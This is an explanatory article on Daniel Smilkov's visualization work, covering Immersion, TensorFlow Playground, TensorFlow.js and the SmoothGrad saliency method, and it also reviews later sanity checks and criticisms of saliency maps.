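# Daniel Smilkov's work on SmoothGrad, saliency maps and visual tools for understanding neural networks

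## Smilkov's career and his browser tools for showing how networks learn

Daniel Smilkov is an engineer who works on machine learning and data visualization. At Google he was first author of the papers on TensorFlow Playground, the Embedding Projector, SmoothGrad and TensorFlow.js. TensorFlow Playground is a web page where anyone can train a small neural network and watch it change. The Embedding Projector displays large data sets as clouds of points. SmoothGrad is a method for cleaning up the pictures that estimate which pixels mattered to an image classifier. TensorFlow.js is a library that runs machine learning inside a web browser. Nearly all of this is joint work, most often with Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, so its claims belong to all the co-authors.

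A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs on example data are mostly right. Engineers can therefore print every number in a trained network and still not know why it labelled a photograph "cat". Most of Smilkov's tools are attempts to turn those numbers into something a person can look at and, where possible, manipulate.

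### Career

Smilkov studied at the MIT Media Lab, where his master's thesis, *Understanding email communication patterns* (2014), was about a tool for visualizing email. He then joined Google. By 2018 he was a lead engineer on TensorFlow.js, according to a speaker's biography from O'Reilly (2018), a publisher that also ran AI conferences. The biography lists the Embedding Projector, "new saliency techniques for neural networks" and the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer as his earlier projects. The Graph Visualizer gives developers a high-level view of the computation graph of a program written in TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning library. The graph shows which operations feed their results into which others, and developers view it in TensorBoard, TensorFlow's companion program for inspecting models.

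These projects came out of Big Picture, a visualization team within the research division Google Brain. The team's old project page, Google's *Big Picture Group*, lists the Graph Visualizer, Playground, the Embedding Projector and SmoothGrad. According to a notice there, Big Picture has since become part of People + AI Research, or PAIR. In *Selected Research*, Wattenberg, who co-founded PAIR, dates the team's tools for understanding models to 2016–2018. On another page, *Machine Learning*, he sums up a lesson of that period: "Don't just debug the model, debug the data."

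In 2023 Smilkov and Nikhil Thorat, his colleague on TensorFlow.js, founded Lilac, a Boston startup with a tool for exploring the text that developers feed to language models. The data company Databricks bought Lilac on 19 March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, and both founders joined Databricks, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Databricks acquires AI dataset management startup Lilac* (2024). TechTarget's *Databricks acquisition of Lilac targets GenAI development* credits each founder with more than a decade at Google, which is hard to reconcile with Smilkov's 2014 degree and 2023 startup. At Databricks, both men helped write a product announcement about grading AI agents, software that carries out tasks with a language model. The announcement, *Introducing Enhanced Agent Evaluation* by Peter, Smilkov and colleagues, presented custom metrics, an AI judge that applies written guidelines, and an app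 for collecting experts' feedback.

### Immersion

Smilkov's first tool to draw press attention was Immersion, which was unrelated to neural networks. It showed a Gmail user's correspondence as a network of people, and went live on 30 June 2013. Smilkov made it at the Media Lab with Deepak Jagdish, a fellow student, and César Hidalgo, the professor who advised them both. The Daily Dot described Jagdish as the large-scale data specialist of the three and Smilkov as someone who had worked in network science. Jagdish also wrote a master's thesis on Immersion, *Platform for visualization and temporal analysis of email data* (2014).

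Immersion used only email metadata. It took the From, To and Cc fields and the timestamp from each message and, according to MIT Media Lab's *Immersion* page, "not a single word of any email's subject or body content". In *The Power of Metadata*, a joint talk at TEDxCambridge, Jagdish and Smilkov (2013) explained how the program turned those fields into a picture. Each contact is a circle, sized by the number of emails exchanged with that person. A line joins two contacts if both took part in the same conversations with the account's owner. Suppose the owner has exchanged forty emails with Ana and ten with Ben, and six of those emails included all three people. Ana's circle is then bigger than Ben's, and a line joins them. When the user clicks on Ana, the thickness of that line reflects the shared emails.

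The program places people who often appear in the same conversations near one another and gives each such community its own colour. A bar chart shows how a relationship grew or faded over the years. Another view lists the people a given contact introduced to the user. Smilkov demonstrated this view on his own account and remarked that Hidalgo had clearly widened his network.

Four email header fields can reveal quite a lot. Jagdish opened the talk with a chart of the emails he had sent over five years, built only from their dates. An office mate who knew nothing of his history saw the change in the second half of 2010 and asked whether he had been through a difficult personal time. Jagdish had, because an important relationship had ended. The reporter behind WAMC's *An MIT Project That Lets You Spy On Yourself* (2013) got a map with orange circles for colleagues, purple for Brooklyn, brown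 for college and one big red circle for a mother, and called the experience "fun and kind of creepy". Both cases are anecdotes, but the office mate's is more telling because people reading their own maps already know what to look for.

The makers presented the privacy lesson as part of the tool's purpose. In a description reproduced in FlowingData's *A people centric view of your Gmail inbox* (2013), they promised that users could always delete their data and said the tool "helps explore privacy by showing users data that they have already shared". In the talk, Smilkov said people fail to grasp metadata because the interfaces to it are "shallow and repetitive". For decades, email programs had listed messages by time, with new ones pushing out the old, which hid the patterns across thousands of messages. Smilkov expresses no view on AI safety, risk or governance in the talk, the abstract of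 his thesis, or the papers on Playground and TensorFlow.js.

### TensorFlow Playground

Playground applied the same approach to neural networks, laying out existing numbers differently and letting people click. In *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) described two obstacles for newcomers. They must translate equations into a mental picture, and they lack the intuition and experience that experts rely on, as much as on theory, to choose many of a network's settings. Acquiring that intuition normally means coding and training many networks. Chris Olah's interactive essays and Andrej Karpathy's JavaScript library had already put running networks in the browser. Playground added a design meant for constant experimentation and showed a picture inside every part of the network at once.

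Playground's networks work on simple problems. Each data point has two coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between −1 and 1, and in the classification tasks the network assigns each point to one of two groups. The screen shows the inputs on the left, columns of small boxes joined by curves in the middle, and a square on the right with the network's output for every possible point.

Each box is a unit, the basic working part of a network. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

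*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)

The output *a* is the unit's activation. For example, a unit might have both weights equal to 1, a bias of 0, and tanh as *f*. Tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The point (0.5, −0.2) then gives a sum of 0.3 and an activation of about 0.29, and the point (−0.5, 0.2) gives an activation of about −0.29. The activation is zero along the diagonal *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0.

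Playground repeats this calculation for every point in the square and colours each point by the result, which produces the heatmap inside the box. With tanh, one corner is one colour and the opposite corner is another, with a straight border between them. With ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, half the square is a single colour and the colour in the other half strengthens steadily away from the border. The curves between boxes represent the weights. A curve's thickness shows the size of the weight, and so how strong its influence is, while its colour shows whether the weight is positive or negative.

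A layer is a column of units that all take their inputs from the column before it. A single unit with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ can only draw a straight border, which cannot separate a disc of points from a ring around it. But a unit in the second layer takes the first layer's activations as its inputs. If three first-layer units have borders tilted in three directions, a later unit can respond most strongly where their regions overlap, which is a closed patch in the middle. Playground shows this progression from left to right, with plain halves first, then bent and enclosed shapes, then the network's final output. As a shortcut, the user can switch on extra inputs such as *x*₁² and *x*₂². A single unit can then compute *x*₁² + *x*₂² − 0.25, whose border is a circle of radius 0.5, so a linear classifier solves a problem that is not linear in the original coordinates.

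When the user presses play, training starts. The program computes a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the data, and then the gradient of that loss: the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes slightly. (SmoothGrad starts from a gradient too, but one taken with respect to the pixels of an image.) Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

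new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (rate for *w*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, which the user sets. If the loss's rate of change with respect to the weight is 2 and *η* is 0.03, the weight drops by 0.06. The program repeats this update thousands of times, while the curves change thickness, the heatmaps shift and a graph in the corner plots the loss. Other controls set the number of layers and units, the function *f*, the noise in the data, the batch size (how many data points go into each step) and regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights.

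The hardest of the four built-in data sets is a pair of interleaved spirals. A small network with only *x*₁ and *x*₂ as inputs usually fails to separate them, because it has only a few straight borders to fit around the two curved arms. The user can watch it fail, then add units, layers or extra inputs and try again. Smilkov and colleagues saw onlookers "laugh and even gasp" at the failures, and Reddit users competed to solve the spirals and posted screenshots of the settings that worked.

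The pictures show some things that a loss graph doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, several units in the first hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) have heatmaps that already match the correct answer, so a viewer can see without any calculation that the later layers are mostly unnecessary. A low loss would have shown only that the network as a whole succeeded.

Failed training also shows up in the drawing, in more than one way. Often the weights shrink towards zero and the heatmaps never get more complex from left to right. In the case the paper illustrates, the team set the learning rate to its maximum, which instead produced thick curves and harsh, high-contrast heatmaps. This probably happened because oversized steps threw the weights far past any good value, and large weights push units to their extremes almost everywhere. Both networks get the answer wrong but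 need different fixes, and the drawing helps to tell them apart.

Playground can show a unit's entire behaviour in a small square because there are only two inputs, so the square contains every possible combination of them. A typical image classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs, too many to plot this way. Playground is therefore useful for teaching what units and layers do, but it cannot be used to find out what the units in a large network do. The team hoped for minimal "research playgrounds" that might yield new insights, but acknowledged that research often needs more data and computing power than a browser offers.

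The evidence that people learn from Playground is informal. Smilkov and his colleagues chose the controls based on their experience teaching software engineers. They found it invaluable that the page's address stores the current settings, because a teacher can turn a series of links into a step-by-step lesson. They also cite earlier research that animation helps when it shows a simulation. But they report no controlled test, such as one comparing the exam results of students who used Playground and students who used a textbook. When an audience gasps as a network fails on the spiral data, that shows they were paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that they could later choose a sensible learning rate.

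Despite its name, TensorFlow Playground did not run on TensorFlow. It had to work inside a browser, so the team wrote a small neural network library for it. The library was enough for networks of a few dozen units, but anything the size of a real image classifier needed a different engine.

### From deeplearn.js to TensorFlow.js

Big Picture next built deeplearn.js, which Google described as a "hardware-accelerated machine intelligence library for the web". Thorat's profile on Observable, a site for sharing code notebooks, names him as the co-creator of deeplearn.js. He and Smilkov then developed the idea further in TensorFlow.js, which Google launched in March 2018, and they share first authorship of the paper on it. In *TensorFlow.js*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2019) gave several reasons for doing machine learning in browsers, including the popularity of teaching visualizations such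 as Playground. They also noted that a web page needs no installation and that users' data can stay on their own devices.

The obstacle was speed, because JavaScript, the language of web pages, is slow at bulk arithmetic. Deep learning normally runs on a graphics chip (GPU), which does thousands of small calculations at once. For security reasons, browsers don't give web pages direct access to the GPU, but they do offer WebGL, a standard for drawing 2D and 3D graphics on it. The team therefore wrote its arithmetic as WebGL drawing operations.

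The basic object in TensorFlow.js is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list, a table or a stack of tables. WebGL has no tensors, but it does have textures, the grids of pixels that games wrap around objects. The library stores a tensor as a texture, with one number per pixel in the channel that normally holds the amount of red. To add two tables, it has the chip draw a square onto a third, blank texture. For every pixel of a drawing, the chip runs a small program called a fragment shader, which normally picks a colour. This shader instead reads the numbers at the same position in the two input textures and returns their sum as the "colour", so the third texture ends up holding the answer.

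Multiplying two tables *A* and *B*, the operation that takes up much of a network's work, goes the same way with a longer shader. The pixel in row *i* and column *j* of the result needs

*C*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢ₁*B*₁ⱼ + *A*ᵢ₂*B*₂ⱼ + … + *A*ᵢₙ*B*ₙⱼ

so its copy of the program steps along row *i* of *A* and down column *j* of *B*, adding as it goes. If the result has 100 rows and 100 columns, the chip runs 10,000 copies of the program. None of them has to wait for another, and that independence is where the speed comes from.

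Textures are flat, while tensors may have four or more dimensions, so the team wrote a compiler that translates a request for "batch, row, column, depth" into a position on the flat grid. Using all four colour channels of a pixel instead of one made some models 1.3 to 1.4 times faster. Rounding also caused errors on phones. Programmers often add a tiny number, here 0.00000001, before taking a logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is not a usable number. Many phone chips store numbers in 16 bits, which cannot represent anything that small, so they silently rounded it to zero. The library now adjusts the added number to suit the device.

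To measure the gain, Smilkov and colleagues timed MobileNet, a compact image classifier, on a single picture and averaged over 100 runs. Plain JavaScript on a 2014 MacBook Pro took 3,426 milliseconds. WebGL took 49 milliseconds on the same laptop and 5 on a desktop with a GTX 1080 graphics card. The laptop figure matters most for interactive tools, because at 49 milliseconds per image a program can process about twenty images a second and keep up with a webcam.

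WebGL was still slower than CUDA, chip maker Nvidia's system for general computing, which runs outside the browser. On the same GTX 1080, the CUDA version took 3 milliseconds, compared with 5 for WebGL, but overall the team found CUDA 3 to 10 times faster. They attributed the gap to WebGL's lack of shared memory, which meant that copies of a shader could not pass intermediate results to one another. In 2019 they expected WebGPU, a planned web standard for general computing on graphics chips, to help close the gap.

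TensorFlow.js also computes gradients automatically, so a web page can train a network as well as run one, as an explanatory tool like Playground must. GAN Lab, by Kahng and colleagues (2018), is one such tool. It deals with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data, a second learns to tell it from real data, and each improves in response to the other. This process is hard to follow in equations, and GAN Lab lets non-experts watch it during training. In Teachable Machine, another early project, visitors train an image classifier with their webcam, without writing code. It drew more than 450,000 unique visits.

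## How SmoothGrad sharpens a saliency map

An image classifier has far too many inputs for heatmaps like Playground's, so people usually ask instead which pixels in one particular photograph would change the result most if they changed slightly. A saliency map shows the answer as an image, with brighter pixels for larger estimated effects. The SmoothGrad paper calls this a "sensitivity map."

### The gradient map

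A classifier gives every possible label a number, the class score, and picks the label with the highest one. If *S*_c(*x*) is the score of label *c* for image *x*, the plainest saliency map is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels:

*M*_c(*x*) = ∂*S*_c(*x*)/∂*x*

The gradient of the score is a list with one entry for each colour value in the image. If the entry for one pixel's red value is 3, then raising that value by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.003. The network's weights stay fixed.

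In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained why these numbers can be read as importance. Very close to a given image, a deep network's score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient supplies the weights. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. To get one brightness per pixel, they took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. The whole map needs a single backward pass through the network.

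Simonyan and colleagues also used these maps in a contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, but their network was trained only on labels, without marked object positions. So the maps contain information about where objects are.

Gradient maps are also speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a map for a photograph of a gazelle in which some bright pixels looked randomly chosen, and the map only roughly matched the regions a person would pick out.

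### Why the maps look noisy

The network may really depend on pixels scattered across the picture, in which case a cleaner map would be less accurate than the noisy one. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could rule this out in advance.

Another is saturation, which means that a feature has already pushed the score as far as it will go. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 its slope is zero, so the gradient gives *x* no credit, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline image *x*′, usually all black, and fades it gradually into the real one:

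attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (average of ∂*S*_c/∂*x*ᵢ along the way)

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. With many pixels, the attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline image's score.

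Saturation explains why an important pixel might look dark, but it less easily explains why unimportant pixels look bright. Smilkov's team proposed an explanation they believed was new, that the gradient may fluctuate sharply and meaninglessly with tiny changes in the input. Ordinary training rewards correct scores but does nothing to make the gradient vary smoothly. In networks built from ReLU units, the gradient can also change abruptly because a unit's contribution to it switches on or off as the unit's input crosses zero.

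To show the fluctuation, the team added a small amount of random noise to an image, making a second image that looks identical to a person. They then moved from the first to the second in small steps. At each step they computed the gradient for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, and divided it by the largest entry in the whole gradient to check that the swings were big enough to matter. The three gradient values changed substantially, even though the classifier labelled every image along the path correctly. Saliency maps made at the two ends of the path could therefore show that pixel quite differently.

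This is decent evidence that the fluctuation exists, but it comes from one pixel in one image and doesn't show how much of the speckle is due to fluctuation. The team called their explanation a conjecture and asked for further evidence for or against it.

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, complained that researchers were building methods on such hypotheses without verifying them. They tested the idea that the noise is informative by replacing the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch could not help predict the label, but the trained network's saliency maps were still bright there. They attribute this to networks failing to filter out irrelevant features. The result shows that a bright pixel need not be useful for predicting the label. It is weaker evidence that the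 map is wrong about the network, since a network can respond to a patch that is irrelevant to the label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features.

### Averaging over noisy copies

If the gradient at one exact point is erratic, an average over nearby points should be more stable. An exact average over every nearby image is out of reach, because an image has so many dimensions, so SmoothGrad takes a random sample:

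1. Choose a noise level *σ* and a number of copies *n*.
2. Copy the image and add a separate random number to each colour value, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*.
3. Compute the gradient map of the copy, for the same label *c*.
4. Repeat until there are *n* maps, then average them pixel by pixel.

As a formula, with *ε*ₖ for the noise in copy *k*:

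SmoothGrad map = (1/*n*) × [*M*_c(*x* + *ε*₁) + *M*_c(*x* + *ε*₂) + … + *M*_c(*x* + *ε*ₙ)]

SmoothGrad adds noise to the image rather than directly to the saliency map. It then averages each pixel's saliency across the noisy versions of the image, whereas blurring the finished map would mix neighbouring pixels.

A function of one variable shows what the averaging does. Take

*S*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(100*x*)

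This is a straight line with a tiny ripple, never more than 0.01 away from the line. Its slope is 1 + cos(100*x*), which is 2 at *x* = 0 and 0 at *x* = π/100, about 0.03 further along. A gradient map would show *x* as very important at one point and irrelevant at the other. Averaged over Gaussian noise, the slope becomes

1 + e^(−(100*σ*)²/2) × cos(100*x*)

and the size of *σ* decides how much of the ripple is left:

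| Noise *σ* | Average slope at *x* = 0 | Average slope at *x* = π/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With *σ* = 0.05, both points get an average slope of about 1, the slope of the underlying line. These averages are exact, but a real run estimates them from only *n* samples. The individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so 50 samples give a standard error of 0.7/√50, or about 0.1. Halving that error would take 200 samples, so the benefit of extra copies soon tapers off. Extra copies also don't remove every kind of variation. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that SmoothGrad maps can still differ from one training run to another.

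### The gradient of a blurred function

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier's score function. The blurred function gives each image the average score of all its noisy copies, so its gradient is the average of the gradients at those copies. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) derives this formally and proves that the estimate converges to the blurred function's gradient as the number of samples grows. As *σ* shrinks to zero, the blurred function approaches the original.

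Apart from sampling error, then, a SmoothGrad map gives the exact gradient of a smoothed function that the classifier does not compute. How well it explains the real classifier depends on the size of change someone cares about. In the example, moving *x* from 0 to 0.01 raises *S* by about 0.018, close to the 0.02 predicted by the raw slope of 2. Moving *x* from 0 to 0.063, one full ripple, raises *S* by 0.063, as the smoothed slope of 1 predicts.

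Smoothing is a problem when the ripple matters. The functions *x* and *x* + 0.01 sin(100*x*) have practically the same smoothed slope at *σ* = 0.05, so nobody could tell from that slope which one a network had learned. If a classifier relied on fine, scattered detail, averaging could remove the evidence of it. Zhou and colleagues similarly write that nobody can guarantee that a smoothed gradient faithfully represents the original.

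The evidence for fluctuation also comes from much weaker noise than SmoothGrad usually adds. The noise along the path of identical-looking images had a standard deviation of 0.01, which is 1 percent of the pixel range if values run from 0 to 1, or 0.5 percent if they run from −1 to 1. SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 20 percent, enough for a person to easily tell the copies from the original. Averaging over them may therefore remove more than meaningless fluctuation.

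### What the team saw

Smilkov and colleagues tried the method on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and on a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They measured noise as a share of the range between an image's lowest and highest pixel values, so for values from 0 to 255, a level of 10 percent means *σ* = 25.5. On five gazelle photographs, with 50 copies of each, noise of 10 to 20 percent gave the best balance between a sharp map and one that kept the structure of the picture. The best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies.

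They then compared four methods on a random sample of 200 images: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation comes from *Striving for Simplicity*, by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014). Computing a gradient means passing a signal backwards from the score to the pixels, and the signal stops at any ReLU unit that was off. Guided Backpropagation also stops negative signals at these units, which discards evidence against the label and leaves a crisper picture. Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

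SmoothGrad's highlights stayed on the object more consistently than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on pictures with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. The team didn't know why, but suggested that noise might affect smooth and textured regions differently. If so, a fluctuating gradient might not explain all of the sharpening.

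Another comparison used pictures containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog. The team made a map for each label, rescaled both to the range 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other, so that a good method would colour one animal red and the other blue. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the two best, and Guided Backpropagation worst. SmoothGrad can also be combined with any other gradient-based method by averaging that method's maps over noisy copies of the image. This made the maps from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation look more coherent.

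Adding noise to the images during training, an old technique for helping networks cope with unfamiliar data, also made the maps cleaner. Of the four combinations, using noise in both training and SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. But training with noise produces a different network, so its clearer map does not explain the original one. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) later found that adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made the maps sparser and steadier under small changes to the input. But it also meant the maps could change even when the prediction stayed the same and the scores barely moved.

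The people who invented SmoothGrad made all the judgments in the 2017 paper by eye because, they said, there was "no ground truth" to measure a map against. Judging a map by whether it highlights the object assumes that the network uses the object, which it may not. In one of the examples from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlighted the leaf under a cabbage butterfly as well as the insect. That could be a flaw in the method, or a correct picture of a network that has learned to associate this butterfly with leaves. A viewer who prefers tidier maps would rate this one lower in either case.

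### Turning numbers into a picture

Smilkov and colleagues also found that the choice of colours could greatly change a viewer's impression of a saliency map, whatever method produced it. The sign of a gradient often depends on the context. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a light background may lower it. The ball matters equally in both pictures, so for ImageNet the team got clearer maps by using absolute values, which ignore the sign. In MNIST the digits are always white, so a positive gradient means evidence for the label and the sign is worth keeping.

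The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If two noisy copies give a pixel slopes of +1 and −1, the average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that only the signed average is the gradient of a blurred model. If absolute values are taken after averaging, for display, the map still shows the size of that gradient.

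A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the largest value is 100 times a typical one and is shown at full brightness, the typical pixel gets 1 percent of that brightness and the map looks almost entirely black. To prevent this, the team capped the values at the 99th percentile.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the image. This makes sense for a weighted sum, where weight times pixel value is what that pixel contributes to the total. It also makes maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black and white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. If black is stored as 0, the product is 0 for every black pixel, so the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognized it correctly. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the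 same problem, because the difference between the pixel and the baseline, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, is zero there.

### The code and a browser version

Smilkov and colleagues presented SmoothGrad at a visualization workshop at ICML 2017, a major machine learning conference, and published their code along with a website of maps for more than 200 images. An early release on PyPI, *Saliency methods for TensorFlow*, offered plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the score changes. Users could combine any of these methods with SmoothGrad.

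The later version, PAIR's *Saliency Library*, works with any machine learning framework. It defaults to 15 percent noise and 25 copies, half the number at which the team stopped seeing improvement. One display function shows absolute values and another keeps the signs, and both cap values at a percentile. The library's "magnitude" setting is on by default. In MONAI, a medical imaging library, the SmoothGrad setting of the same name squares the gradients before adding them, so opposite signs cannot cancel. If PAIR's setting works the same way, its default output is not the average in the paper's formula.

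SmoothGrad can also run in the browser. In October 2018, Lin announced a web tool for altering images to fool a classifier and invited others to add more saliency methods (*Real-time adversarial attacks with Tensorflow.js*, Lin, 2018). Smilkov replied with a link to a notebook by Aman Tiwari that computed SmoothGrad in TensorFlow.js. Lin's tool had depended on a recent fix to TensorFlow.js, which previously could not compute gradients for one of MobileNet's main operations.

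## What tests of SmoothGrad found

SmoothGrad's inventors judged it by looking at the maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how misleading this can be. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no network or training data, but its pictures looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A viewer who expects a bird classifier to respond to the bird would find either picture convincing. Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the SmoothGrad paper, and Adebayo's team thanked Wattenberg, another SmoothGrad author, for critical feedback.

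They proposed two randomization tests, which destroy what a network has learned and check whether the map changes.

### Randomizing the weights

The first test starts from a trained network and works down from the top layer, the one nearest the output:

1. Make a saliency map of an image.
2. Replace the top layer's weights with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until all the weights are random.
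4. Compare each new map with the original.

For Inception v3 this took 17 stages. The team also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the others intact, and got similar results. One measure they used to compare two maps was rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from the activations of a late layer. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together. Their maps did not change no matter how much of the network the team randomized. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same with trained weights as with random ones, so a doctor could not have used it to find out what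 the network had learned about bones.

Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation stayed high when the team ignored the signs of the values. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The result was probably mixed because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which preserves the photograph's shapes even if the gradients are meaningless.

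The paper's stated conclusions on this test don't mention SmoothGrad, but the paper does include a calculation for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient of such a model is the same everywhere, so averaging it over noisy copies returns the weights themselves, and changing the weights changes the map. This is reassuring, but a linear model doesn't need SmoothGrad. Some later papers report the conclusions loosely. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, cite the tests as evidence that SmoothGrad and GradCAM may be unfaithful to the model, although GradCAM passed.

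### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained a network until it matched more than 95 percent of these shuffled labels, which it could only do by memorizing them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then made maps of the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels. If, for example, diagnoses are assigned to medical scans at random and the explanation stays the same, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

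SmoothGrad and plain gradient maps changed substantially in this test, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. The team thought an analyst could mistake the memorizing network's Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones.

SmoothGrad passed both tests, which is necessary for a method to be useful but not sufficient. A map that doesn't depend on the network can't help anyone debug it. But a program that drew new random dots for every network would also pass, because its output would always change.

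### Disputes over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had skewed the results of earlier sanity checks. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit in an MNIST image, but a random network may respond to the digit too, because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks would then reveal nothing about the method.

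Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use a specific part of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the damage. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation maps now differed clearly between trained and random networks, and in the paired photographs they marked the espresso. Plain gradients did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld, who did not test SmoothGrad, concluded that the randomization tests may be so easy to pass that they cannot distinguish between methods.

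Their result shows that Guided Backpropagation does not always ignore the network, but it may still do so on ordinary photographs with one central object, where people often use it. Adebayo's team also cited theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the tests to rank methods. One of the measures in the 2018 paper, the structural similarity index, compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch. It includes the factor

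(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*)

where *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are the variances of the two patches, *σ*_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, two identical patches give 1, while two patches of unrelated noise give 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Since a low similarity counts as success, pure noise scores almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues note that gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, and that SmoothGrad shares this property to a lesser degree. A plain gradient map could therefore beat a SmoothGrad map in this test simply by being more speckled.

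Binder and colleagues also found that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, random weights above them can't make the network respond to it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3 percent. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after randomization. They agree that a map should depend on the weights, but they would use the test only to detect whether it does.

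### What people read in the maps

A map could depend on the network and still mislead the person looking at it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept such as "striped" affects a class score. Three of SmoothGrad's five authors worked on the paper.

The team built a data set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each one. They trained one network with captions that always matched the object and another with random words as captions. They then tested both networks on pictures without captions, since a network that had relied on the picture rather than the caption would stay accurate. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture.

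Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then looked at saliency maps from one of the two networks. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three objects and two kinds of map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. In each task they saw four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

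Workers using the maps correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Fifty workers did six tasks each, giving 300 answers. With that many answers, chance alone produces swings of about 3 percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs with matching captions, they judged the caption more important, when the image actually was.

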